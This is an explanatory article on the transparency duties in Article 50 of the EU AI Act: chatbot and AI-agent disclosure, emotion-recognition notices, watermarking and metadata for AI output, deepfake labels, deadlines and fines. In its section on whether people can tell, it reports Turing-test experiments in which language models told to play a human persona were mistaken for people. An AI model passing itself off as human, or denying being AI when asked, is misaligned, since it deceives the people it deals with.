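# Article 50 of the EU AI Act: transparency duties for chatbots, synthetic content and deepfakes

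## What Article 50 requires, of whom and from when

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and grades AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, sets a long list of requirements for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves most other systems with few rules or none. Article 50 addresses the narrower concern that people will mistake a machine for a human, or a fabricated picture, voice or article for a genuine one. Since 2 August 2026, it has required companies and public bodies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, or with certain content that AI has made or altered.

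A system that complies with Article 50 can still be unlawful. For example, an employer that tells its staff it is using software to detect their emotions may still break the Act, because a different article prohibits emotion recognition at work.

### Providers and deployers

Article 50 places duties on providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority. One organisation can be both, for example if it builds its own image generator and then uses it to make deepfakes. A company that retrains someone else's generative system and launches the result under its own brand becomes the provider of the new system.

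In many cases, whether someone is a deployer depends on the word "authority". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), authority means responsibility for deciding to use the system and for how it is used, and does not require technical control of the software. An advertising agency that makes a deepfake is therefore the deployer, rather than its animator who typed the prompt. The client is not a deployer if it merely ordered the advert and left the agency to decide whether and how to use AI. Platforms and broadcasters that only pass on other people's content are not deployers either.

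The Act also exempts anyone who uses AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. Roughly, an activity is professional if it brings regular economic benefit or involves any trade or freelance work. In its questions and answers on *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission confirms that the rules do not cover someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media, and it gives no limit on the size of the audience. The provider's duties still apply, whoever the user is. Software that puts a relative's face on a Christmas card must mark the picture in a form that other software can read, even though the sender does not have to label it.

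Systems that serve only scientific research are exempt, along with their output, until somebody uses them for anything else. Open-source systems are not exempt, but the makers of open-source components, such as a model or dataset that does not amount to a working AI system, have no duties under Article 50. The Commission still encourages them to build in marking so that companies further down the chain can comply more easily.

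### The four duties and the rule they share

| Paragraph | Who owes the duty | What the duty is | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider of a system meant to interact directly with people | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI | The people interacting with it |
| 50(2) | Provider of a system that generates or manipulates images, video, audio or text | Mark the output in machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-made or AI-altered | People exposed to the content |
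| 50(3) | Deployer of a system that reads emotions or sorts people into categories from biometric data | Inform people that the system is operating | The people exposed to it |
| 50(4) | Deployer that uses AI to make deepfakes, or text informing the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI made or altered the content | People exposed to the content |

All four duties have exceptions for systems that the law authorises for fighting crime, though the terms differ. The other exceptions vary by duty. For instance, a chatbot needs no notice if it is obviously an AI, and a newspaper need not label an AI-written article that an editor has properly reviewed and taken responsibility for.

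Under Article 50(5), the information required by all of these duties must be clear and distinguishable, meet any applicable accessibility requirements, and reach people no later than their first interaction or exposure. The European Commission reads "clear" as noticeable and easy to understand, and "distinguishable" as easy to tell apart from the surrounding content. A line in the terms of use or a notice under several layers of menus meets neither requirement. If the audience foreseeably includes children, they must also be able to understand the information.

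"First" applies to each person separately. Every new viewer of a deepfake has a first exposure, so a label that the uploader shows once and then removes is not enough. A notice in the opening seconds of a broadcast may not be enough either. If people can be expected to tune in halfway through, the deployer should repeat the notice later where possible. For a chatbot, the minimum is one notice at the start of each session.

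A single product can trigger several duties. Suppose a newspaper licenses an image-making chatbot from a software company and puts it on its website unchanged. The software company is the provider, so it must ensure that the chatbot tells readers they are talking to an AI system and that every picture carries a machine-readable mark. Both duties apply even if the picture shows something imaginary.

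Suppose the newspaper's picture desk uses the same chatbot to produce a photorealistic image of a real minister at a meeting that never took place, and runs it above a story. The newspaper is a deployer and the image is a deepfake, so the newspaper must give readers a label they can see without any special tool. The software company's hidden mark is not a substitute. If the newspaper had commissioned the chatbot and launched it under its own name, it would also be the provider and would have all three duties.

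The case is harder if a reader asks the newspaper's chatbot for a fake photograph of the minister. The reader is acting privately and so does not have to label the image, but it is less clear whether the newspaper does. The European Commission says only that the deployer of such a system "may" also have to comply with Article 50(4). The answer seems to depend largely on how much the newspaper controls what readers do with the tool, because authority in the Commission's sense extends to a system's outputs.

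### Companies outside the EU

A company in California or Shenzhen that places a chatbot on the EU market has the same duties as one in Paris. The Act also covers foreign providers that never entered the EU market if people use their system's output in the Union. Read literally, this rule would cover almost any image generator in the world, because a picture made anywhere can be viewed in the EU. The European Commission therefore says that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use further downstream should not by itself bring such a provider under Article 50. National authorities may still treat the output itself as non-compliant.

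Foreign deployers fall under the rules if they foresee that their content will circulate in the Union, and the Commission counts posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet as an example. Content falls outside the rules only if it reaches Europeans through channels the deployer could neither foresee nor control. The law firm Reed Smith concludes that a foreign company will struggle to avoid the duty to label online deepfakes unless it blocks access from the EU. That seems right, and it makes the rule for deployers much wider than the one for providers.

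### The dates, and how they moved

Article 50 was always due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, mainly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The law firm CMS reported in *Digital omnibus on AI* that the proposal would have given providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 February 2027 to comply with the marking duty in Article 50(2).

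The Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept that date in its negotiating position. Parliament wanted half the time, with a deadline of 2 November 2026. The compromise was four months, to 2 December 2026, a date none of the institutions had originally asked for. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), attributes it to a last-minute deal in the final negotiations.

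Article 111(4) of the AI Act gives providers of older systems extra months to comply. The European Parliament and Council added it through the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), with the stated aim of letting providers adapt without disrupting the market. The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, so these providers had very little notice that the extension was law.

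The Omnibus postponed only the marking duty in Article 50(2), and only for systems launched before 2 August 2026. It did not postpone the duty to inform people about chatbots, the duty to inform them about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, or the duty to label deepfakes and public-interest text. A chatbot from 2024 that also makes pictures therefore had to identify itself as AI from August, but its pictures could go unmarked until December. Some summaries blur this distinction, including the Commission's own page on the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which describes the grace period as though it also covered the labelling duty. Article 111(4) mentions only Article 50(2). Since 2 December 2026, all four duties have applied to old and new systems alike.

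The longer delays in the Omnibus, to December 2027 and August 2028, apply to high-risk systems. So the law firm Cooley lists Article 50's duties for new systems among the parts of the Act whose schedule did not change.

Images, audio and video generated before 2 August 2026 need no mark or label. For public-interest text, the cut-off applies to the date of publication. An AI-written article from July 2026 needs no label if a website published it that month, but if the website published it in September, it needs one unless it qualifies for the editorial review exception. The Commission encourages organisations to label old deepfakes anyway, but does not expect them to search their archives or reprint packaging.

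The Commission's guidance is slightly inconsistent on whether a deepfake made in July but first released in September needs a label. The Guidelines exempt it because only the date of generation matters under them. In *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, another set of questions and answers, the Commission exempts content that was "generated and already made available" before 2 August, so this deepfake would need a label. The Guidelines are more formal and probably prevail in practice, but a cautious publisher would label the deepfake.

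### How much weight the Code and the Guidelines carry

Article 50 does not specify how to mark a file or word a label. Two non-binding documents provide that detail.

The first is the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, a voluntary set of commitments with one section for providers on marking and detection and another for deployers on labels. The AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises parts of the AI Act, launched the drafting process in September 2025. Six independent experts drafted the Code, and more than 187 participants from industry, academia, civil society and governments took part in the process over three rounds of consultation. The final text came out on 10 June 2026, and the Commission plans to review it at least every two years. On 8 July the Commission found the Code adequate for showing compliance, and the AI Board, in which the member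 states sit, agreed a day later.

According to the adequacy finding, as quoted by Reed Smith, adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so a signatory can keep every commitment and still lose a case. Signing brings mostly procedural benefits. Authorities will concentrate on whether the signatory has kept to the Code, and they may count its efforts in its favour when they set a fine. Signatories must accept a whole section rather than pick individual commitments.

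A company that does not sign the Code commits no offence, but it must show by other means that it complies. The European Commission expects it to explain its measures in detail, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code. The company should also expect more requests for information. The Code is therefore somewhat less voluntary than it sounds, because companies that don't sign it are still judged against it.

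Under the old Article 50(7), the Commission could approve such a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would have given the code general validity across the EU. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council removed that power on the ground that such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity (the rule in EU product law that whoever follows an official standard counts as compliant until someone shows otherwise). The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate. If it finds a code inadequate, it may write common rules that would bind every provider and deployer in scope. This gave the companies that helped to shape the Code a reason to make it adequate.

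About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. The official list, which the European Commission last updated on 18 November, has 266 signatories. Of these, 103 signed the providers' section and 219 the deployers' section, including 56 that signed both. The providers include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral, as well as Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, and Synthesia, which makes video avatars. The deployers are more varied and include Lufthansa, Bulgari, Getty Images, the National Bank of Romania, the European Court of Auditors, and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites.

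Amazon, Apple, Adobe, Elon Musk's xAI, the image generator Midjourney and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs are not on the list. They may or may not mark their output, but supervisors must assess several well-known image and voice generators without relying on adherence to the Code.

The Guidelines, the second document, set out how the Commission interprets the law itself: who is covered, what counts as a deepfake and where the exceptions end. The Commission published a first version, *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), on 8 May. On 20 July it approved the content of the final text, and explained in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that formal adoption would wait for the translations and that the Guidelines would apply only from then. The page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers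 and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which the Commission updated on 5 November 2026, describes them as adopted and includes the other language versions. The duties were therefore fully in force for up to three months before the Guidelines applied.

The practical loss was small, because the Guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Guidelines still have some legal effect, since Article 99(1) requires member states to take them into account when implementing their penalty rules.

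### Supervision and fines

By default, each member state's market surveillance authority checks compliance with the AI Act. The European Data Protection Supervisor does this for the EU's own institutions. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may lodge a complaint, even if it did not affect them, and authorities can also act without one.

The AI Office is the exception, and the Omnibus expanded its role. It now has exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose AI model (a model that can serve many different purposes) where the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both model and system. It also has exclusive competence over AI systems that are part of the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. There are exceptions, including for banks, police and border authorities.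 The European Commission calls the Office's role "limited", which is a fair description of the number of systems covered but less so of the number of users, since the most popular chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, run on their makers' own models.

National authorities still supervise deployers, unless the deployer belongs to the same group as the provider. In the newspaper case, the AI Office would supervise the software company if its chatbot ran on its own general-purpose model, while the authority in the newspaper's country would supervise the newspaper's use of the deepfake. A national authority that suspects a provider supervised by the AI Office can ask the Office to act. The Office then has four months to agree or explain why it won't.

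The new Articles 75a to 75d give the AI Office powers much like those of a competition authority. It can demand information, inspect business premises, order a company to provide access to its AI system and explain it, and accept commitments that then become binding. It must publish its decisions, including any fine. A company that defies an order also risks periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about EUR 274,000 a day for a firm with an annual turnover of EUR 2 billion.

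National enforcement has developed more slowly. Poland's AI office began work on 28 October 2026, with powers to inspect companies, order corrections, take systems out of use and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The report, by the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng, cites the Polish digital ministry and calls the office the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up. If so, the duties had applied for almost three months before any member state had a dedicated authority in place.

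The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of EUR 2 billion, the maximum is EUR 60 million. For a large company with a turnover below EUR 500 million, it is EUR 15 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower figure applies, so a firm with a turnover of EUR 10 million can be fined at most EUR 300,000.

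The Omnibus extended this more lenient rule to "small mid-caps", firms that have outgrown the small-business category. The law firm Orrick, in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), gives the thresholds as fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to EUR 150 million or a balance sheet of up to EUR 129 million. For a firm at that turnover limit, the maximum fine falls from EUR 15 million under the original Act to EUR 4.5 million. Fines can be lower than these caps, and authorities must weigh the gravity and duration of the breach, whether it was deliberate, and how far the company cooperated. EU institutions face a separate maximum of EUR 750,000.

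## Telling people about chatbots, AI agents and biometric systems

Two of the four duties in Article 50 involve telling people that a machine is present, rather than marking or labelling what it has made. Article 50(1) covers systems that interact with people, and Article 50(3) covers systems that read emotions or sort people into categories from their faces, voices or bodies. The Code doesn't cover either duty, and the European Commission lets companies choose their own measures but expects them to take the Guidelines into account.

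### Which systems must identify themselves

Under the European Commission's non-binding Guidelines, a system falls under Article 50(1) if it meets four conditions. It must be an AI system, its provider must intend it to interact, the interaction must be direct, and it must be with a natural person (a human being, not a company). The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives providers the same four conditions, so at least one national body is following the Guidelines.

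A traditional out-of-office email and a rule-based program that sends stock answers both fail the first condition, because neither is an AI system under the Act. Article 50(1) therefore does not apply to them, even though a customer may be just as mistaken about who is replying.

A helpdesk chatbot meets all four conditions. Interaction means a two-way exchange in which the system responds to what a person says or does. One question and one answer can be enough, and the system may start the exchange. Spam filters and face-recognition gates do not interact in this sense. The European Commission also excludes recommender systems, translation tools and route planners that answer a single query. The route planner is an awkward example, since a single question and answer can count. Presumably it lacks the "genuine conversational or responsive character" that the Commission looks for, but the provider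 of a simple question-answering tool may struggle to tell whether its tool counts as interactive.

If a customer emails a complaint to an energy company, an AI system drafts the answer, and an employee reads, corrects and sends it, the customer is dealing with the employee. The interaction with the AI is not direct, so no notice is necessary. A company cannot escape the duty merely because a human could have stepped in. If a conversation mixes AI-written and human-written messages, the AI-written ones need disclosure unless a person has properly reviewed and sent them. The European Commission's Guidelines set no threshold for how much reading makes a review proper, although a customer is hardly dealing with an employee who approves three hundred drafts an hour.

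### AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks for someone, such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. Article 50(1) covers it if it can interact with people while doing them. For example, an agent might email a supplier to order printer paper. The supplier is a company, but a sales clerk probably reads the email, and the clerk is a natural person. If another agent handles the supplier's orders and the exchange is not meant to reach a human, the duty does not apply.

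The agent's provider often cannot know in advance which of these will happen. The European Commission says the provider must then design the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a human. The agent must also identify itself to the person who gave it the task, at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorisation and reporting.

The European Commission says agents should disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. The email to the supplier might therefore begin by saying that an AI agent is writing for a particular dental practice. But the consolidated text of the Act on the Commission's *Article 50* page requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission goes further because it thinks people need to know who authorised the agent and who is accountable for what it does. This is sensible,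 since a clerk about to accept an order needs to know who will pay for it. Still, a provider fined only because its agent failed to say whom it was acting for would have a decent argument in court that the Act doesn't require this.

A name in an email is also easy to fake. The European Commission would like agents to prove their identity where feasible, and suggests using the EU Digital Identity Wallet, which can hold electronic attestations of who an agent is and what it may do.

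### What counts as adequate notice

The provider can choose the form of the notice. A chatbot can open by saying that it is an AI system, a telephone assistant can say so aloud, and an agent's email can carry a label at the top. The European Commission recommends combining text, sound and symbols where appropriate, and placing a written notice near the box where people type. A distinctive tone may help blind users but is not enough by itself.

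Several common practices also fail if the provider relies on them alone:

- a line in the terms and conditions, the web address or the documentation
- an invisible watermark or metadata, which the person in the conversation cannot perceive
- the word "assistant", which could equally describe a human
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI", which does not identify the system in question
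- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models), which means little to many users

The provider must consider children, elderly people and people with disabilities even if it did not design the product for them. If the general public can use a chatbot, these groups are part of its audience.

One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The European Commission is wary of asking for too many notices, because people stop noticing banners they see all the time. However, it thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, including AI companions, to which users may become attached, conversations with people who are vulnerable or in distress, and advice on money, insurance, law or health. General-purpose chatbots also discuss health and legal problems, so their providers cannot safely assume that a single notice is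 enough. The Guidelines don't say how often reminders should appear, so providers must decide for themselves.

The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or the conversation suggests that they are confused about this.

### When the machine is obvious

No notice is needed if it is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with AI. The standard comes from EU consumer law, where courts and regulators use it to describe the average consumer. A provider that relies on this exception must show that it applies.

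The European Commission sets out two steps for a provider to take before judging whether its system is obviously AI. The provider first works out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target market. It then asks how informed and careful an average member of that audience would be in the circumstances. There must be "almost no doubt" that the AI would be obvious to such a person.

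A code assistant available only to professional developers passes the obviousness test, because its users have no reason to expect a human and can easily recognise that its suggestions come from a machine. This result depends heavily on the restricted audience. If the provider opened the assistant to schoolchildren learning to program, it could no longer rely on the example. A robot pet that closely resembles a real animal and behaves like one fails the test, because its design makes people unsure what they are dealing with. Visible mechanical parts would help its maker's case.

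Under the Guidelines, a provider cannot rely on the obviousness exception if the public can use the system and that public includes vulnerable people for whom the AI is less obvious. Read strictly, this rules out the exception for almost any consumer product. Yet the European Commission also lists AI built into home appliances as obvious, although children and elderly people use ovens and washing machines too. The likely explanation is that nobody expects to communicate with a person through an appliance, whereas a chat window could have a human at the other end. For a chat window open to the public, providing a short notice is much easier than arguing that the AI is obvious.

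A provider that is exempt because its use of AI is obvious may still have to disclose it under consumer law. The fact that AI runs a subscription service may be an essential characteristic that the seller must disclose before the customer enters the contract.

### Can people tell?

The European Commission says that people who are generally aware of AI do not necessarily recognise it in a particular exchange. This is its reply to the objection providers can make that users learn nothing new from notices because most now know what chatbots are.

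The best evidence for this reply comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers, and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, one participant exchanged text messages with a human and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the human. Random guessing would pick the AI as the human half the time.

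When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B reached 56% with the same instructions. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 reached only 36%. The older GPT-4o, also without the persona, reached 21%, about the same as the 23% for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

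Jones and Bergen also found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently improved participants' accuracy across the two groups. That analysis was exploratory, but it counts directly against the objection. The participants also had an advantage that customers lack, because they knew that one of their two partners was a machine and were trying to identify it.

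However, the researchers had told the models to pass as human, which an ordinary helpdesk chatbot doesn't need to do. The 73% therefore shows what can happen when somebody wants a bot to seem human, but it is a poor estimate of how often people mistake normal customer-service bots for staff. A page of instructions was enough to get that result, and a business that licenses a chatbot can often write such instructions itself. Article 50(1) binds only the provider, so the provider has to build a notice that still works when its customer gives the chatbot a human name and a chatty manner. Participants asked outright whether they were talking to a human in 19% of games. A commercial chatbot that answered yes would breach the duty as the Commission reads it.

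*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticizes several recent experiments, including an earlier one by Jones and Bergen with GPT-4, for using a very simple version of the test in which humans do not perform well. The 2025 games were also short, with a median of eight messages, which is a good reason not to infer human-like intelligence from the results. Their length matters much less for Article 50(1), because a customer asking about a late parcel may not exchange more than eight messages either.

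Voice systems did worse, and none passed the test in *Human or Machine?* (2026). Participants also sometimes took real people for machines, judging human dialogues to be human at most 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. Younger participants did better than older ones, which supports the Commission's advice to expect less of an audience that includes elderly people, although Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of age. *Human or Machine?* also suggests that the test may become harder for machines to pass as the public grows more familiar with AI. That could strengthen the objection over time, but only if people learn faster than the systems improve.

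These experiments suggest that many people will not recognise an AI system without a notice. They do not test the Commission's further assumption that people who receive a notice will trust the system more appropriately.

### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

Article 50(3) binds the deployer instead of the provider. This makes sense, since the shop that installs a camera can more easily put up a sign than the company that wrote the software.

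An emotion recognition system is an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial expressions or voice. A biometric categorisation system uses biometric data to assign people to categories, for example by age or gender. Features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons don't count as biometric categorisation systems.

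The deployer must tell everyone exposed to the system, including children, that it is operating. The deployer does not have to explain why, or what else it does with the data, though data protection law may require that separately. The duty also covers systems that analyse recordings afterwards. The European Commission's examples are a pop-up before a computer game that reads players' emotions, and a sign at every entrance to an exhibition room where cameras sort visitors by age.

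Article 50(3) requires deployers to disclose little about emotion recognition. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) acknowledge serious concerns about its scientific basis, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Deployers do not have to mention these concerns, so they can tell a player that a game is reading her emotions without telling her that the readings may be wrong.

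A shop might use a camera that estimates customers' ages to stop minors buying tobacco. This is biometric categorisation, so the shop must tell its customers about it. Under the European Commission's draft, the system is not high-risk, because age is not one of the sensitive characteristics listed in EU data protection law, but the shop must still inform people.

**Voice analysis of callers' emotions.** A call centre that uses pitch, tone and volume to detect angry callers is using emotion recognition, even if it never identifies them. It must tell callers before the analysis begins. The system is also high-risk, like every emotion recognition system that the Act does not prohibit. The law firm Arthur Cox gives 2 December 2027 as the new deadline for the high-risk rules on biometric systems, so callers have a right to notice more than a year before those rules apply.

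The call centre may be allowed to use the software on a customer's voice but not on an employee's, even during the same call. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical and safety reasons, and CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* gives a call centre tracking its employees' anger as an example of a banned use.

**Sentiment analysis of written text.** A program that infers anger from the wording of an email does not use biometric data, so it is not an emotion recognition system and Article 50(3) does not apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* likewise notes that the workplace ban does not cover emotions inferred from written text. The ban therefore does not stop an employer from scanning employees' messages for anger, although it does prohibit scanning their faces for it. However, the European Commission's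 draft treats keystroke patterns as biometric data, so software that guesses a customer's gender from typing rhythm is biometric categorisation and needs a notice.

Other cases depend on what counts as an emotion. Pain and fatigue do not, so a car that detects a drowsy driver is outside the definition of emotion recognition. Observing a smile is also outside it, unless the system uses the smile to infer how the person feels. The Future of Privacy Forum considers these distinctions slight and says it is unclear whether mood counts as an emotion. The European Commission's draft suggests that it does, since its examples of emotion recognition include a smart watch that monitors its wearer's mood.

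The Act prohibits using biometric categorisation to infer an individual's race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation, sex life or trade union membership. Systems that infer other sensitive characteristics, such as ethnic origin or health, are high-risk. Deployers of any biometric categorisation system must also comply with data protection law, and they may combine the information required by that law and by Article 50 in one notice.

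### Exceptions for law enforcement

The transparency duties have exceptions for fighting crime, because an undercover AI agent would be of little use if it had to disclose that it was an AI. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the wording of these exceptions varies from duty to duty.

| Duty | Legal basis | Purposes | Conditions in the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1), interactive systems | Authorised by law | Detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime | Safeguards for third parties; does not cover systems the public can use to report crime |
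| 50(2), marking | Authorised by law | Detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime | None stated |
| 50(3), emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Permitted by law | Detect, prevent or investigate crime | Safeguards for third parties; compliance with EU law |
| 50(4), deepfakes and public-interest text | Authorised by law | Detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime | None stated |

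The European Commission says that, for the exception in Article 50(1) to apply, the authorising law must clearly specify the purposes and circumstances of use and provide safeguards, but need not name a particular AI system. Public authorities other than the police can also qualify. If an authority uses the same chatbot for investigations and ordinary enquiries, the exception covers only the investigations. A police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must always identify itself as AI, and so must a bank's AI hotline for reporting fraud.

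"Permitted" in Article 50(3) is a looser standard than "authorised" in Article 50(1). The European Commission considers it enough that the general rules on police powers allow officers to use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation without telling the people concerned, subject to safeguards. The law does not have to expressly authorise covert use. Article 50(3) is stricter in another respect, because its exception omits prosecution. Read literally, it would require a prosecutor to inform the person in a recorded interview if the prosecutor ran emotion recognition on the recording after the investigation had ended. The Guidelines do not discuss this case.

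## Machine-readable marking and detection of AI output

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark output as AI-generated within the output itself, in a form that software can read. A notice at the start of a conversation can work for a chatbot, but a generated picture needs its own mark because it often reaches people who never used the system that made it, after others have cropped, compressed and reposted it.

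The European Commission's Guidelines require providers to mark AI output and give others a way to read the marks.

The rule that information must reach people by their first exposure is hard to apply to a mark that nobody can see. The Commission interprets "first exposure" here as the moment when someone who wants to check the content opens the detection solution. This reading is generous, because people who never check learn nothing from the mark. The duty therefore mainly helps platforms, fact-checkers and researchers.

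### The four qualities

The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. Suppose an image generator makes a picture of a flooded street. Its marking and detection are reliable if the detector recognises the untouched picture and does not flag genuine photographs of floods. They are robust if they still work after someone crops the picture, takes a screenshot of it or tries to remove the mark. They are effective if ordinary people can get and understand the result. They are interoperable if detection works across companies, so that someone who doesn't know which generator made the picture can still check it.

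Providers must meet these requirements only as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the costs and the state of the art. The European Commission treats feasibility as objective, so a start-up cannot use a lack of engineers as an excuse for not adopting a method that others already use. Providers can still take costs into account where more marking would add little. The state of the art means accepted good practice, not experimental research. It changes over time, and providers must keep up with it.

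### Which output needs a mark

The duty covers audio, images, video and text, including virtual reality and work that mixes human and AI material. Apart from the law-enforcement exception, there are two exceptions in the Act. One is for systems that only assist with standard editing. The other is for systems that do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The European Commission gives examples on both sides of the line:

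| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Translating an article | Summarising it |
| Correcting its grammar | Rewriting it so that style, structure and meaning change |
| Minor colour correction | Replacing a face |
| Blurring a face | Removing a person in a way that changes the meaning |
| Transcribing a conversation | Generating speech in a particular person's voice |

Translation is exempt from marking, even though the machine chooses every word, because the meaning comes from the original. A summary is not exempt because it involves decisions about what to leave out, although a bad translation may distort an article more than a careful summary would. Whether a colour change needs a mark is a matter of degree. Colourising a black-and-white photograph does not require one, but changing someone's skin colour does.

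Source code is also outside the duty, in this case because computers execute it. In the first draft of the Code, the European Commission (2025) was still asking how providers could mark software, but the Guidelines exclude code and the comments that form part of it. If a chatbot writes a program and then explains it in four paragraphs, only the explanation needs a mark.

Web pages are harder to classify. The Guidelines exclude content in a markup language, and HTML is one, but the Code's glossary lists text in HTML files among the kinds that can carry metadata. The sensible reading is that the exclusion covers the HTML tags but not the article text between them.

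Many products do both exempt and non-exempt work. A writing assistant may correct commas for one request and rewrite the whole text for the next. Only the second result needs a mark, so the provider must either tell such requests apart or mark everything. Marking everything is simpler, but a detector might then flag a student's own essay because the assistant fixed its spelling.

The European Commission also excludes single words, image captions, messages that only machines read, and intermediate steps in making a film or game from the marking duty. An AI agent's emails must be marked, but its reasoning and clicks on web pages do not need to be. Strictly technical business output is exempt if only a limited, predefined group of professionals within the provider's and deployer's organisations will see it and safeguards keep it there. Live content that nobody records, as in some video games,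 may go unmarked if marking is not feasible and the players know that AI is generating it.

### What providers promise in the Code

Signatories of the Code's first section accept that no single technique now achieves all four qualities for most content. The European Commission's final text therefore asks for two layers in most cases:

| Output | Marks required |
|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Signed metadata and a watermark |
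| Text in a file such as a PDF or Word document | Signed metadata and a watermark, unless the text is very short |
| Free-form text of more than 200 tokens, such as a chatbot's answer | A watermark |
| Free-form text of fewer than 200 tokens | None |
| Output that cannot leave a closed physical product, such as a car's navigation system | One layer |

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file, stating that AI made or altered the content. The provider signs the record with a private cryptographic key and adds the time. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has changed what the provider signed. The Code does not name a standard, but IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, concludes that only C2PA meets the description. C2PA is an open standard for recording a file's origin and history.

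Metadata is easy to lose because a screenshot creates a new file without it. A watermark stays with the content in such cases because it consists of small changes to the pixels, the sound or the choice of words.

Providers can choose to add fingerprinting, which stores a compact description of each output for later comparison, or logging, which stores the output itself. Neither method is enough on its own. Users must be able to control what a log contains and how long the provider keeps it.

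Signatories also promise to preserve existing metadata, as far as feasible, when a user feeds marked content into their system. They must prohibit users from deliberately removing or tampering with metadata, and they may not sell or promote tools for getting around the marks.

Providers must offer detection for free. A provider with fewer than 1,000,000 monthly users may charge heavy users a reasonable fee if the detector is expensive to run, but authorities, media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society organisations never pay. Providers must delete submitted content immediately after the check, though they may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for security. On request, they must supply a signed copy of the result, which a journalist could keep as evidence.

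The European Commission's Code leaves a large gap in the detection of AI-generated text. Because text watermarks are less reliable, signatories may restrict the detector for free-form text to verified experts. A reader who suspects that a chatbot wrote an online article may therefore have no way to check. This is hard to reconcile with the Guidelines, under which detection must be available to the people who may be exposed to the content. The Commission has nevertheless found the Code adequate.

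Finding no marks proves little, because a human may have made the content, another company's system may have generated it, or the marks may be gone.

IPTC notes that fact-checkers must upload an image to each provider's system in turn. This takes time and increases the risk of false alarms. If 100 independent detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photographs, a genuine photograph would have a 63% chance of being flagged by at least one of them.

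By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable. They can adopt a common access method that routes queries to the right detector, put a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that identifies the detector to use, join a shared detection service, or use a comparable solution. A signpost would largely prevent false alarms from adding up across detectors because the checker would consult only one, but a common access method that queried every detector would still have this problem.

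### How the Code changed between drafts

The first draft was stricter on record-keeping. According to the law firm Ashurst, it called for fingerprinting or logging wherever metadata or watermarks might fail. Both were already optional in the second draft.

The *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) required a second, publicly readable watermark in images, audio and video. In the final Code, this is only one of the ways to achieve interoperability. The second draft also exempted very short text without specifying a length, and the final Code sets the threshold at 200 tokens. The draft allowed providers to rely on other companies' marking tools only if those companies had adhered to the Code, a condition the final version drops. The final version also no longer calls for detectors to indicate how confident they are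 in a result, which is a pity, because a yes or no answer doesn't distinguish a strong match from a weak one.

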